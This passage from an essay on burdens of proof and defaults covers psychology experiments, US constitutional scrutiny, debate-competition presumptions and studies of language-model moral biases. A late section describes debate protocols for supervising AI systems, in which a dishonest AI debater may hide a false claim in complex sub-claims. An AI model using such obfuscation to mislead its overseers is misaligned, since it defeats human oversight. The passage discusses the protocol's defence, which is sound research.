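At the first stage, there was some sign that people adjusted the standard to fit their decision. Those who let the case continue put the standard at 55%, while people who had not decided any case put it at 68%. But some may have let the case continue because they already thought the standard was low. At the final stage, people who found for the plaintiff read the standard as slightly higher than people who found against her. Lavie and colleagues suggest that some of those who rejected the claim wanted to show that it failed even a fairly low standard. The two sides' views of the standard grew closer even as they disagreed more about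 the evidence.

Other experiments have found that people adjust the standard of proof more to fit their verdicts. In a study by Phillips, people playing accountants decided whether there was significant doubt about a company's finances, and those who decided in the company's favour interpreted "significant doubt" differently from those who decided against it. Glöckner and Engel found that people who voted to convict a defendant put the criminal standard about five percentage points lower than people who voted to acquit. A written standard of proof therefore seems to protect judges somewhat from their own preferences, but they may still reach the verdict they want by changing their view of the arguments.

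People who found for the plaintiff rated her claim at 76% on average, below the 79% they said the standard required. Many of them must have broken their own rule or, more likely, used a lower threshold than the one they stated. The Swiss judges showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. A debating society that wants to know its judges' real standard of proof should compare their verdicts with how convinced they were, as Schweizer did, and not just ask them what their standard is.

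### From people's habits to a justified default

A judge may also favour existing law before he considers the burden of proof. Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall (2009) found that people treat something's existence as a sign that it is good. People even found a galaxy shape more attractive when told it was more common. A judge with this bias will find the arguments for a ban a little stronger in a country that already has one. A status-quo default would then help the same side a second time, and he might never notice that the debate was close.

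The experiments do not show that favouring existing law is a mistake. Someone who accepts Cohen's view that we should preserve existing valuable things could say the participants were right to be cautious. But the experiments do not support Cohen's view either, since people would show the same pattern whether they had a good reason for it or only a habit.

Zamir and Ritov try to use psychology to justify placing the burden of proof on the plaintiff. They argue that if people suffer more from losses than they benefit from equal gains, a mistaken order to pay does more harm than a mistaken refusal. They say this argument would support a standard of proof considerably higher than 51%, but that other considerations count against raising it that far. Their argument is better than an appeal to intuition because it gives a reason why the two errors differ.

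Schweizer replies that what counts as a loss depends on where we start counting. A driver who has to pay for damaging someone's car experiences the payment as a loss, and the car's owner experiences it as a gain compared with having a damaged car. But compared with having the undamaged car she owned before the accident, she has suffered a loss too. Schweizer sees no good reason to count the driver's loss and ignore hers. This is Sunstein's problem about baselines again. In the country with the ban, legalisation gives a dying patient something new compared with current law. Compared with the time before she fell ill, when she could have ended her life without help, the ban leaves her with a loss that legalisation would repair. Opponents of legalisation can choose a baseline too, and say that legalisation takes away a patient's assurance that no doctor will ever help to end her life.

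The experiments are more useful to a judge checking whether he follows his own principles. Suppose he says wrongly banning assisted dying and wrongly allowing it would be equally bad, but finds he wants to be 63% sure before he changes the law. He may have a good reason, such as the expense or disruption of changing it. If he can't think of one, he should lower his threshold or reconsider whether the two errors are equally bad. He can also imagine hearing the same speeches in a neighbouring country with the opposite law, and ask whether he would find the same speaker more convincing there.

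## Records from courts and debating competitions

American judges and student debaters have long worked under explicit burdens of proof, and people have counted how often each side won. These were real contests, unlike the experiments with imaginary barns and loans. But nobody assigned the burdens at random, so it is hard to tell whether a side lost because of its burden or because it had the weaker case.

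### Levels of scrutiny as burdens

When someone claims that a law violates the US Constitution, judges choose a level of scrutiny. The level determines who has to make a case about the law, and how strong that case must be. The US Supreme Court, in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), described three levels:

| Level | Who has the burden | What that side must show | Typical laws |
|---|---|---|---|
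| Rational basis | The challenger | No conceivable facts would give the law a reasonable basis | Business rules, age limits |
| Intermediate | The government | The law serves an important aim, and its means are substantially related to that aim | Laws that distinguish by sex |
| Strict | The government | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | Laws that distinguish by race or restrict fundamental rights |

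The Court has applied the lowest level of scrutiny to assisted dying. In *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), it upheld New York's ban on assisting suicide, although the state let patients refuse life-sustaining treatment. The justices held that these laws treated everybody alike, because any competent person could refuse treatment and nobody could help with a suicide. Under this test, the speaker for permission could not overturn a ban by arguing only as well as her opponent. She would have to show that the ban had no reasonable basis, which would be hard when her opponent can point to the risk of pressure from relatives.

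She would do better if she persuaded the judges that choosing how to die is a fundamental right, because the burden would then be on the state to justify its ban. But she would have to win much of the moral argument first.

Rational-basis review would presumably also protect a law permitting assisted dying. It therefore works much like the status-quo default, except that a law has the advantage from the day it passes, so judges avoid Whately's problem of deciding which practice counts as the existing one.

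### From O'Gorman to "every conceivable basis"

Challengers did not always have such a heavy burden. Early in the twentieth century, the Supreme Court often treated freedom of contract as the rule and business regulation as an exception that needed defending, as it did in *Lochner*. Justice Louis Brandeis helped change this in *O'Gorman and Young v. Hartford Insurance Co.* (1931). According to Barnett, Brandeis revived an old presumption that state laws are valid and applied it to business regulation. Opponents of such a law now had to produce facts showing that the problem it addressed did not exist or that the remedy was unsuitable. The Harvard professor James Thayer had proposed a similar rule in 1893, arguing that the Constitution often leaves legislators a range of reasonable choices.

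Walton Hamilton, a law professor at Yale, admired Brandeis's decision to change the presumption. The change made many statutes easier to defend, whereas filling the opinion with evidence about insurance would have saved only one. Hamilton thought the change might have gone almost unnoticed if the dissenting justices had not objected to it, which fits Gaskins's account of burden-shifting.

Barnett, who would rather presume in favour of liberty, finds this ironic. As a lawyer, Brandeis had defended Oregon's limit on women's working hours with a brief that had two pages on the law and 110 on the harm done by long hours. Once judges presumed that the facts supported a government's economic regulation, its lawyers no longer needed such evidence to defend it.

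The Court confirmed the presumption in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), when it upheld a ban on shipping a kind of imitation milk between states. By 1993, in *FCC v. Beach Communications*, it was requiring challengers to rule out every conceivable basis for a law, including reasons the legislature had never considered. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that this amounted to no review at all, and de Jasay thought nobody could meet this kind of burden. Judges evidently do not always apply the rule literally, since challengers have occasionally won. In 1985, for example, the Court found no rational basis for a city's use of its zoning law to block a group home for people with intellectual disabilities.

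A footnote in *Carolene Products* suggested that the presumption of constitutionality might be weaker when a law appeared to violate a specific constitutional right or reflected prejudice against a minority. Courts later developed this exception into strict scrutiny. *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* (Winkler 2006) explains that judges applying it instead presume the law unconstitutional and make the government defend it.

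Winkler found the phrase in much older disputes over debt. In 1876, the Supreme Court of Georgia heard the case of a man who had transferred land to his wife ten days before a creditor won a judgment against him. The court held that even slight evidence of fraud would require the couple to prove that the transfer was honest. Some scholars similarly defend strict scrutiny of laws as a way to expose bad motives. Others defend it as a way to give rights extra weight while still letting a government restrict them for an especially good reason. In Ullmann-Margalit's terms, the first justification for the burden is epistemic and the second is moral.

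### How often laws survive

Chemerinsky's *In the Balance* (2003) states that every law student learns that the outcome of rights cases depends on the level of scrutiny. The legal scholar Gerald Gunther made the idea famous in 1972, when he called one form of review "'strict' in theory and fatal in fact". If Gunther was right, the choice of burden practically decided the case.

Winkler tested this by collecting every decision that federal courts published between 1990 and 2003 in which they gave a final ruling under strict scrutiny. They applied the test 459 times and upheld the law 137 times, or 30%. He had said beforehand that a survival rate below 10% would support Gunther. The rate depended on the right at stake:

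| Right | Times courts applied strict scrutiny | Laws that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Religious liberty | 73 | 59% |
| Freedom of association | 33 | 33% |
| Equal treatment of groups such as racial minorities | 85 | 27% |
| Other fundamental rights | 46 | 24% |
| Freedom of speech | 222 | 22% |

Without the religious cases, the overall rate falls to 24%. Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny, but they win often enough that the burden alone can't explain the result.

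Laws survive much more often under rational-basis review. A study by Robert Farrell, which Winkler cites, found that the Supreme Court upheld the law in about 90% of its rational-basis rulings between 1973 and 1996. The comparison with Winkler's 30% is rough because Farrell counted only Supreme Court rulings, while 447 of Winkler's 459 came from lower courts.

The difference between 90% and 30% also doesn't measure the effect of the burden, because judges apply strict scrutiny to laws that already look suspicious. Suppose judges used the same test for every law, and found good reasons for 90 of every 100 business regulations but only 30 of every 100 laws that treated races differently. The survival rates would still be 90% and 30%, even though the burden had no effect.

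A burden of proof can also have a large effect that court records don't show. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that people tend to settle or abandon disputes when they can predict who will win. The cases that reach a verdict would then be mostly close ones, and plaintiffs should win about half of them whatever the standard of proof. Winkler's rate is well below 50%, but he notes that most research on this theory concerns private lawsuits. Strict scrutiny may also deter legislators from passing laws they expect courts to strike down, and those laws would not appear in his count.

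The published decisions may be unrepresentative too. Winkler suspects that judges are more likely to publish an opinion when they overturn a law, in which case the true survival rate is above 30%.

### One burden, several standards

Judges apply strict scrutiny more strictly to some government bodies than to others. In Winkler's count, 74% of prison policies and 49% of laws passed by Congress survived it, but courts struck down nearly all local laws. Prisons may have better reasons for their restrictions, or judges may trust prison officials more.

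A closer comparison suggests that trust plays some part. Winkler (2007), in *The Federal Government as a Constitutional Niche in Affirmative Action Cases*, studied race-conscious programmes, for which the Supreme Court requires the same strict scrutiny of state and federal governments. Federal programmes were twice as likely to survive as state ones. Lower courts commonly admitted giving the federal government unusual deference, or reasoned in ways that had the same effect. *Strict Judicial Scrutiny*, a study of the test's history, identifies at least three versions of strict scrutiny under the same name.

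Winkler found no general link between judges' ideology and their votes under strict scrutiny, but he found a close link in cases about race. If a legislature placed a heavy burden on defenders of an assisted-dying law, it could not assume that every judge would require the same amount of proof.

### Uncertain evidence in Skrmetti

In *Skrmetti*, judges applied different burdens to the same law. The 2023 Tennessee law bans doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria (distress caused by a mismatch between a person's gender identity and sex). Doctors may still prescribe these drugs to minors for some other conditions, such as early puberty. Three transgender minors, their parents and a doctor challenged the law.

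The justices first disagreed about how to describe the law. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, held that it distinguishes patients by age and medical condition, so it needs only a rational basis. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, said that it distinguishes them by sex, because a boy may take a drug to look more masculine and a girl may not, and that it should therefore face intermediate scrutiny. Roberts replied that a treatment is defined partly by the condition it treats, so the same drug given for early puberty and for gender dysphoria is two different treatments. This is much like a dispute about baselines, because each description supports a different burden of proof.

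The choice of burden then affected whether the justices counted gaps in the medical evidence for or against Tennessee. The challengers argued that the drugs are about equally risky whatever doctors prescribe them for. The majority answered that this might be true, but that the drugs might instead be riskier for minors with gender dysphoria. It gave states wide discretion where the medicine is uncertain, and upheld the law. Sotomayor pointed out that Tennessee had offered little evidence of a greater risk, and treated this as a reason to doubt the ban.

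The majority declined to place a heavier burden on the state because it thought elected legislators should settle medical and policy disputes of this kind. Justice Clarence Thomas added that a heavier burden would expose states to expensive lawsuits and might discourage them from adopting sensible medical rules. Sotomayor answered that Virginia had also appealed to scientific uncertainty when it defended its ban on interracial marriage in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), and that the Court had rightly refused to defer.

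The lower courts had divided in a similar way. The trial judge used intermediate scrutiny, concluded that the ban on these drugs was probably unconstitutional and blocked it. The appeals court used rational-basis review and reversed him. Tennessee might still have won under heightened scrutiny, so these rulings don't show that the level of scrutiny decided the case. Justice Elena Kagan, in a separate dissent, agreed that the law needed heightened scrutiny but took no view on whether it would pass, because the evidence was "extensive, complex, and disputed".

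### Three levels for one law in Paxton

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which the Court decided nine days later, gives an even clearer example. Texas required commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual material harmful to minors. Each court that heard the case used a different level of scrutiny:

| Court | Level | Result for the age check |
|---|---|---|
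| Trial court | Strict | Unconstitutional |
| Appeals court | Rational basis | Upheld |
| Supreme Court, by 6 votes to 3 | Intermediate | Upheld |

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* is the source for the trial court's ruling, and JURIST's *US Supreme Court upholds Texas pornography age-verification law* (2025) is the source for the appeals court's. According to SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, the majority held that the law only incidentally burdens what adults may see. Thomas, who wrote the majority opinion, called proving one's age a "modest burden". Kagan argued for strict scrutiny on the grounds that the law makes it harder for adults to see material they have a right to see, based on the material's content.

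The two sides agreed about the aim of the law but disagreed about what Texas had to prove about its method. Kagan (2025), in her dissent in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, accepted that states have a compelling interest in protecting children from such material. Under strict scrutiny, Texas would have had to show that no less restrictive method would achieve this aim. Intermediate scrutiny does not require this, as the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, explains in its summary.

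The Court had applied that requirement in 2004, when it ruled against a similar federal law because filtering software would have restricted speech less, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Strict Scrutiny*. We can't be sure that Texas would have lost for the same reason, because filters and age checks have changed since then. But under the heavier burden, the state would at least have had to explain why filters were not enough.

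*Paxton* also raises the possibility that judges choose the level of scrutiny, and so the burden of proof, to suit the verdict. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, says in *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* that the decision "appeared outcome-driven". The same six justices preferred the lower level of scrutiny in both *Skrmetti* and *Paxton*, and the same three preferred the higher one. This pattern fits FIRE's suspicion, but it also fits a sincere disagreement about when courts should defer to legislatures.

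### Presumptions in debating competitions

Debating competitions avoid some of these difficulties. The organisers normally decide which team argues for the motion, so strong teams cannot keep choosing the easier side. Judges also have to pick a winner in most formats, so the rule for close debates is important.

In American policy debate, the affirmative team usually proposes a change to existing policy. It has to identify a serious problem, offer a plan that would work and show that the plan's advantages outweigh its disadvantages. The negative team holds the presumption, so it wins if the affirmative fails to make its case. This rule makes the status quo the default in the competition, which suits motions that call for a change in the law.

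Value debate has had no such settled rule. In 1979 the National Forensic League, which organised school competitions in the United States, introduced Lincoln-Douglas debate, a format for arguments about values. By 1995 the league was telling judges on their ballots that there was no presumption and no burden of proof. But judges still had to choose a winner when they thought the two speakers equally good, so each judge needed a private rule for breaking ties.

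In a debate on the motion "A patient's freedom to choose ought to outweigh the protection of life," a judge could presume in favour of the value that society already accepts, which would depend on the country. He could presume against the riskier value, but the speakers disagree about which that is. He could presume against the motion, but then reversing its wording would favour the other speaker. Or he could presume in favour of what his audience already believes, but then the result might depend on who attended.

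The silence of the rules also let a debater argue from ignorance, by making an unsupported claim and demanding that her opponent disprove it.

### Why the government side loses

In American college parliamentary debate, a government team supports a motion, which changes every round, and an opposition team attacks it. Rutledge (2000), in *Government's Defense of the Status Quo*, reports that government teams had lost about 60% of rounds at most major tournaments over the previous several years. His figure is approximate and covers only the National Parliamentary Debate Association, so it need not hold for other formats.

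No rule of the association gave either side the presumption. Rutledge thinks judges carried the presumption over from policy debate, where many of them had trained. They expected the government to attack existing policy even when the motion did not require it to. He also suspects they wanted the kind of proof policy debaters provide after months of research. Parliamentary teams have only about fifteen minutes to prepare, and judges may sympathize somewhat with the opposition because it has had little chance to prepare against the government's particular case.

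Speaking order probably doesn't explain the imbalance, because the government speaks first and last, which debaters generally regard as an advantage. The government can also choose how to interpret the motion. Some people defend a presumption against the government as compensation for these advantages. If the advantages do help, whatever holds government teams back must outweigh them.

A tie-breaking rule could produce the 60/40 split only if ties were fairly common. Suppose the two sides would otherwise win equally often, a share t of debates end in a tie, and the opposition wins every tie. The opposition's share of wins is then

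0.5(1 − t) + t = 0.6,

which gives t = 0.2. One debate in five would have to be too close for the judge to call.

A higher standard of proof would have the same effect without any ties. If judges' probabilities that the government had made its case were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and they voted for it only above 0.6, the government would win 40% of the time. The short preparation time could also produce this figure with no burden of proof, and so could the motions, if organisers tended to pick ones that were hard to defend.

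Rutledge proposes that government teams defend existing policy more often. A motion such as "This House favors bilingual education" allows this wherever schools already teach in two languages. He borrows a distinction between artificial presumption, which people adopt as a rule of the game, and natural presumption, which favours things as they are. He thinks natural presumption should usually take priority in parliamentary debate, because a smaller change carries less risk. A government team that defended existing policy would then have the presumption in its favour, and Rutledge hopes this would make the results more even.

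Comparing these debates with the usual kind would not isolate the effect of the presumption, because teams would probably defend existing policy when it was easy to defend. Organisers could run a better test by keeping the motion and speaking order the same and randomly assigning half the judges to give ties to the government and half to give them to the opposition. If government teams won 46% of debates before the first group and 40% before the second, the six-point difference would be a fair estimate of the rule's effect. Courts cannot easily do this, because few people would accept a judge deciding at random whether a law needed a compelling justification.

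An even split of wins between the two sides would not prove that the burden was equal either. The government side might have a heavy burden and make up for it by speaking last. Such hidden advantages should roughly cancel out over a tournament if every team argues for the government about as often as for the opposition. They don't cancel out for a patient who wants help to die in the country with the ban, because the patient can't switch sides.

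## Experiments with language models as judges and debaters

Researchers can give a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same dispute twice and change only the default, which a court cannot do. This is possible because a new conversation carries over nothing from the last one. Their experiments suggest that models often have their own defaults on moral questions, which may favour inaction, a particular word or whoever speaks first.

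### Starting an act and stopping it

Suppose a driver hits a deer, which lies badly injured in the road. Her friend knows how to kill it humanely and is waiting for her decision. We ask a model whether she should have him do it. Then we change one detail, so that the friend is about to kill the deer unless she stops him, and ask whether she should stop him.

A model that favours ending the deer's suffering will answer "yes" and then "no", while one that favours sparing its life will answer "no" and then "yes". A model that answers "no" both times has favoured inaction whatever the outcome, because the deer lives in one version and dies in the other. The undecided judge of assisted dying also favours inaction when he declines to lift the ban in one country and declines to restore it in the other.

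In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) first gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good, and showed a stronger omission bias when a moral rule conflicted with it. A second study, with 490 people, found the same omission bias. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", which people did not. Rewording the question could therefore change a model's decision even when the physical action stayed the same. Maier told PsyPost, in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, that nobody should rely uncritically on advice from these models.

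Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test, since the earlier one had only 13 paired stories. They took 680 ambiguous dilemmas and used a model to rewrite them as pairs like the two deer stories. The person about to act was never a boss or a commander, because a model might then decline to interfere out of deference. They also told a model to answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian, who cares about total well-being, and a Kantian, who cares about duties. They kept the 218 pairs on which at least two of these philosophers consistently wanted opposite outcomes, and gave them to eight models:

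| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

A model that tossed a fair coin for every answer would answer "no" twice in 25% of pairs and "yes" twice in another 25%. The difference between the two columns is therefore better evidence of a preference than either column alone. By this measure, seven of the models leaned towards inaction and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards action.

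Lee and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases. Across the eight models, the average rate of double "no" answers was 30% on their 218 pairs, but about 17% on a random sample of all usable pairs. We should expect this difference if the models' preference for inaction works somewhat like a default, since a default matters most when the arguments are close.

Most of these models are small or old, and in each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate. Lee and colleagues also tested five other models, with rates from 6% for GPT-4o to 25% for GLM-4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" twice in 18% of pairs and "yes" twice in under 1%, so nearly all its inconsistent answers favoured inaction. Grok 4.3 answered "no" twice in 12% of pairs and "yes" twice in 15%. A preference for inaction is common but not universal, and we can't infer much from these results about the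 strongest models of late 2026.

Answering "no" twice isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone might think that she shouldn't kill the deer or have it killed, but that she has no right to stop a friend who has decided to do it. Lee and colleagues accept that their test measures a preference for inaction but does not show that action would be morally better.

### Prompts that change the default

Lee and colleagues then tried four ways of making the eight models more consistent. The average results were:

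| Instruction to the model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a general moral principle, then answer | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, then answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, then answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

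The last result is surprising because imagining the reversed default seems like the obvious remedy for both human judges and models. However, both of the instructions that made things worse asked for a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues suspect that the models committed to inaction and then found reasons for it. If so, a judge who tries this remedy should imagine the opposite law before forming a view.

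The two helpful instructions also made models more likely to answer "yes" both times. When Gemma 3 12B reasoned step by step, its double "no" answers fell from 55% to 10%, but its double "yes" answers rose from 1% to 23%, so about half of that drop was a move from one inconsistency to the other. The averages also obscure a failure by Llama 3.1 8B, whose double "no" rate rose from 49% to 90% when it stated a principle first.

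Anyone who uses such a prompt has to decide which preference to remove, and *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that this is itself an ethical choice. Someone who thinks existing law should stand when a debate ends in a draw may want a model to favour inaction in close cases, and would object to removing that preference.

### What a flipped question can hide

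In all these pairs, "no" meant inaction, so a model that answered "no" twice might have been biased toward inaction or just toward the word "no". Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral answers could change when the options' labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views could not be upheld.

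A common check is to ask a model opposite versions of a question in separate conversations. For example, we ask whether it approves of helping a patient to die, and separately whether it opposes doing so. A consistent judge will answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. If the model answers "no" to both, something other than its moral view has affected the answers, but we can't tell whether it was the word "no", its position in the prompt, or a preference for rejecting whatever the question proposed.

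Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences in three steps:

1. He measured the model's moral stance by asking it to rate each course of action on a numerical scale, with no "yes" or "no" to choose.
2. He varied both the question ("approve" or "oppose") and the order in which "yes" and "no" appeared. This separates the effect of position from the effect of the word.
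3. He replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant what. If the model still tends to affirm whatever the question asks, the word and its position cannot be the reason. Huang calls this tendency verdict attachment.

He ran 1.35 million trials on ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 settings, with twenty dilemmas that included assisted dying. Each effect can run from −1 to +1. A positive number means a pull towards "yes", towards the option printed first or towards the affirmative verdict. Two models gave opposite patterns:

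| Effect | Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | GPT-5.6-Luna, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Simple flipped question | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to position | −0.21 | about −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment | +0.04 | +0.42 |

When "yes" was printed first, Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action if that meant answering "yes" than if it meant answering "no". The exact size of the gap is uncertain because Huang had fewer usable answers from this model than he had planned. But with neutral labels, he found no clear preference for affirming or rejecting.

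Luna would pass the simple test, because its score of −0.08 is not clearly different from zero. But with neutral labels, it was about 42 points more likely to endorse a course of action when that meant giving the affirmative answer. It also favored the affirmative answer with every other set of labels in Huang's main comparison.

Flipping the question can fail to reveal a model's bias towards affirming whatever it is asked, because answering "yes" both affirms the proposition and uses a particular word. Suppose a model has a bias of 0.4 towards affirming and an equal bias against the word "yes". The two cancel, so the model appears to judge fairly. If it then has to choose between A and B, the bias against "yes" no longer applies, but the bias towards affirming remains.

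If this tendency carried over to formal debates, it would favour whoever worded the motion. A model like Luna might lean towards legalisation when the motion was "This country should legalise assisted dying" and towards prohibition when it was "This country should ban assisted dying". An organiser could instruct the model to put the burden of proof on the proponent without knowing that it tended to do the opposite.

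The simple test did not always detect the benefit of more reasoning. As Luna's reasoning effort rose, its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22, but its score on the flipped question hardly moved. Huang also found that these effects were largest when a model was nearly undecided. Gemini 3 Flash looked almost unbiased on average, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and Huang attributed its low score to two large pulls in opposite directions. Someone choosing a model as a judge should therefore test it on close questions, since easy ones may not reveal these effects.

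Given Huang's results, some of Sonnet 4.5's double "no" answers in the experiment by Lee and colleagues may have come from a pull toward the word "no" and not from a preference for inaction. But we can't subtract one figure from the other. A pull as strong as the one Huang measured would have produced far more double "no" answers than the 18% Lee and colleagues found, so its strength evidently depends on how the question is asked.

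Huang's best remedy was to let the model state its decision in its own words and have two other models classify it. Both classified 97.5% of 23,035 answers as clear decisions. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and never assigned an answer to opposite sides. The decisions also matched the numerical ratings well, with a typical correlation of 0.87. A debating society could also ask its human judges for a written decision, and let them say that they have not reached one.

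### Who answers first

When several models debate a question, the order in which they answer can also act as a default. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used the 1,000 disputes that had most divided users of an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash could blame the writer, clear the writer, blame everybody, blame nobody or ask for more information. If they disagreed, they read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds.

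When two models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its original verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of its debates with Gemini, whereas Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41% of debates. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 seemed to go along with the earlier answer. It agreed with Claude in the opening round nearly 90% of the time when Claude answered first, 66% when they answered at the same time, and only 40% when GPT-4.1 answered first.

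Sachdeva and van Nuenen separately estimated the models' tendencies to adopt another model's verdict and to repeat their own. If another model had already given a verdict in the same round, the odds of choosing that verdict rose about ninefold for GPT-4.1, about fivefold for Gemini and hardly at all for Claude. But once GPT-4.1 had given a verdict, it was also the most likely of the three to repeat it.

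The format also changed how often a tie rule was needed. Between 9% and 17% of the simultaneous debates ended without agreement after four rounds. When all three models took turns, they agreed on almost every dispute, but partly because some of them followed whoever had already spoken, so the agreement doesn't show that the arguments settled the disputes. Taking turns also gave the first speaker much of the power that a default would have had. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the group cleared the writer in over 70% of disputes, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

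The original instructions told the models to find the correct verdict and not to change their minds merely to reach agreement. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told them to value consensus as much as correctness, the models changed their verdicts more often but agreed no more often. The experiment ran each debate only once and used models that newer ones have replaced, so the figures for particular models may not hold in later tests.

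Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, found a weaker effect of order in political debates. They had a small model play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American in all six speaking orders, and a second model score each speaker's attitude from 1 to 7. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three speakers' average scores started further to the right if the Republican spoke first and further to the left if the Democrat did. The difference had mostly gone by the closing remarks.

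A difference in procedure may explain this. Sachdeva and van Nuenen stopped a debate as soon as the models agreed, which could happen before any of them raised a serious objection. Bandaru and colleagues always ran ten rounds and gave two of the speakers a side to defend. An organiser might therefore reduce the first speaker's advantage by requiring several rounds, or by collecting each judge's opinion before the judges hear one another.

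More rounds of discussion may not be enough to remove the effect of speaking order. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one strong model and two weaker ones discuss exam questions for four rounds. When the strong model spoke last, it had much less influence and the group gave fewer correct answers. Xu and colleagues could show that this order made the group less accurate because the questions had correct answers. In a debate on assisted dying, by contrast, if the speaker for prohibition does better by opening, we can show that the order changed the result, but not that it led to the wrong one.

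### A debate with unequal roles

Some computer scientists deliberately give the debaters unequal roles. They want to use debate to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check directly. One system defends an answer, another looks for flaws, and a person judges a small part of the dispute. However, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into claims so hard that nobody can find the false one, even if both debaters know that one of the claims is false.

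Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, deal with this by changing what each side has to do:

1. The prover proposes an answer and breaks the case for it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses one of these probabilities and says that it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

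If neither side can find a flaw in the other's position, the estimator wins. This puts the burden of proof on the prover. An estimator who suspects a trick can give low probabilities to many of the claims without finding the false one, and the prover then has to identify a claim that the estimator has underrated.

The protocol rejects any argument, even a correct one, whose conclusion depends on very small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims, because it cannot distinguish a fragile true argument from a fragile false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, which makes it a kind of presumption of caution. They prove that an honest prover with a sufficiently stable argument can always win, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without doing much more work. The theorems concern idealised debaters, and the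 current version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a simpler example of a fragile argument. Suppose Alice says that most published papers support a claim, and that two-thirds of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misdescribed. Bob can pick a paper at random from her two-thirds, and his chance of catching a false one is at least

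(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

After ten independent picks, his chance is about 94%. But if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under their protocol, he can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses. Even if a bare majority exists, she has to find a less sensitive argument for it.

### When nobody agrees on the correct answer

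Debate can help people reach a correct answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims. After two AI systems argued opposite sides, the judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. When a single system argued for one side, and that side was correct half the time, accuracy fell from 61% to 60%. Rahman and colleagues could measure accuracy because researchers had already checked the claims against scientific papers, but no such list of answers exists for moral claims.

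The theorems also require correct answers. Brown-Cohen et al. and Li et al. both treat human judgement as an oracle, a source that gives a definite answer to any simple question the debaters ask. Suppose the prover argues for legalising assisted dying and relies on the claim that a free choice outweighs the doctor's duty. A debate about that claim will end with one person's moral opinion, and another person may hold the opposite one.

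If the estimator gives the moral claim a probability of 0.5, the prover may be unable to show that this is too high or too low, in which case she loses. She might have lost for the same reason if she had argued for a ban instead. Rejecting both arguments may do little harm when the aim is to train a cautious AI system, but a country would still either ban the practice or allow it.

Parts of the protocol could still improve a debate over values. Breaking a case into smaller claims shows which disagreements are factual and which are moral. The estimator has to give a number for each claim, so he can't win with vague doubts about everything, as an ordinary opponent sometimes can. Either speaker could also use Li and colleagues' objection. For example, if the case for a ban would fail with a slightly lower estimate of how many patients feel pressure, the speaker for the ban should have to say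 why he trusts the estimate.

### The defaults that developers write

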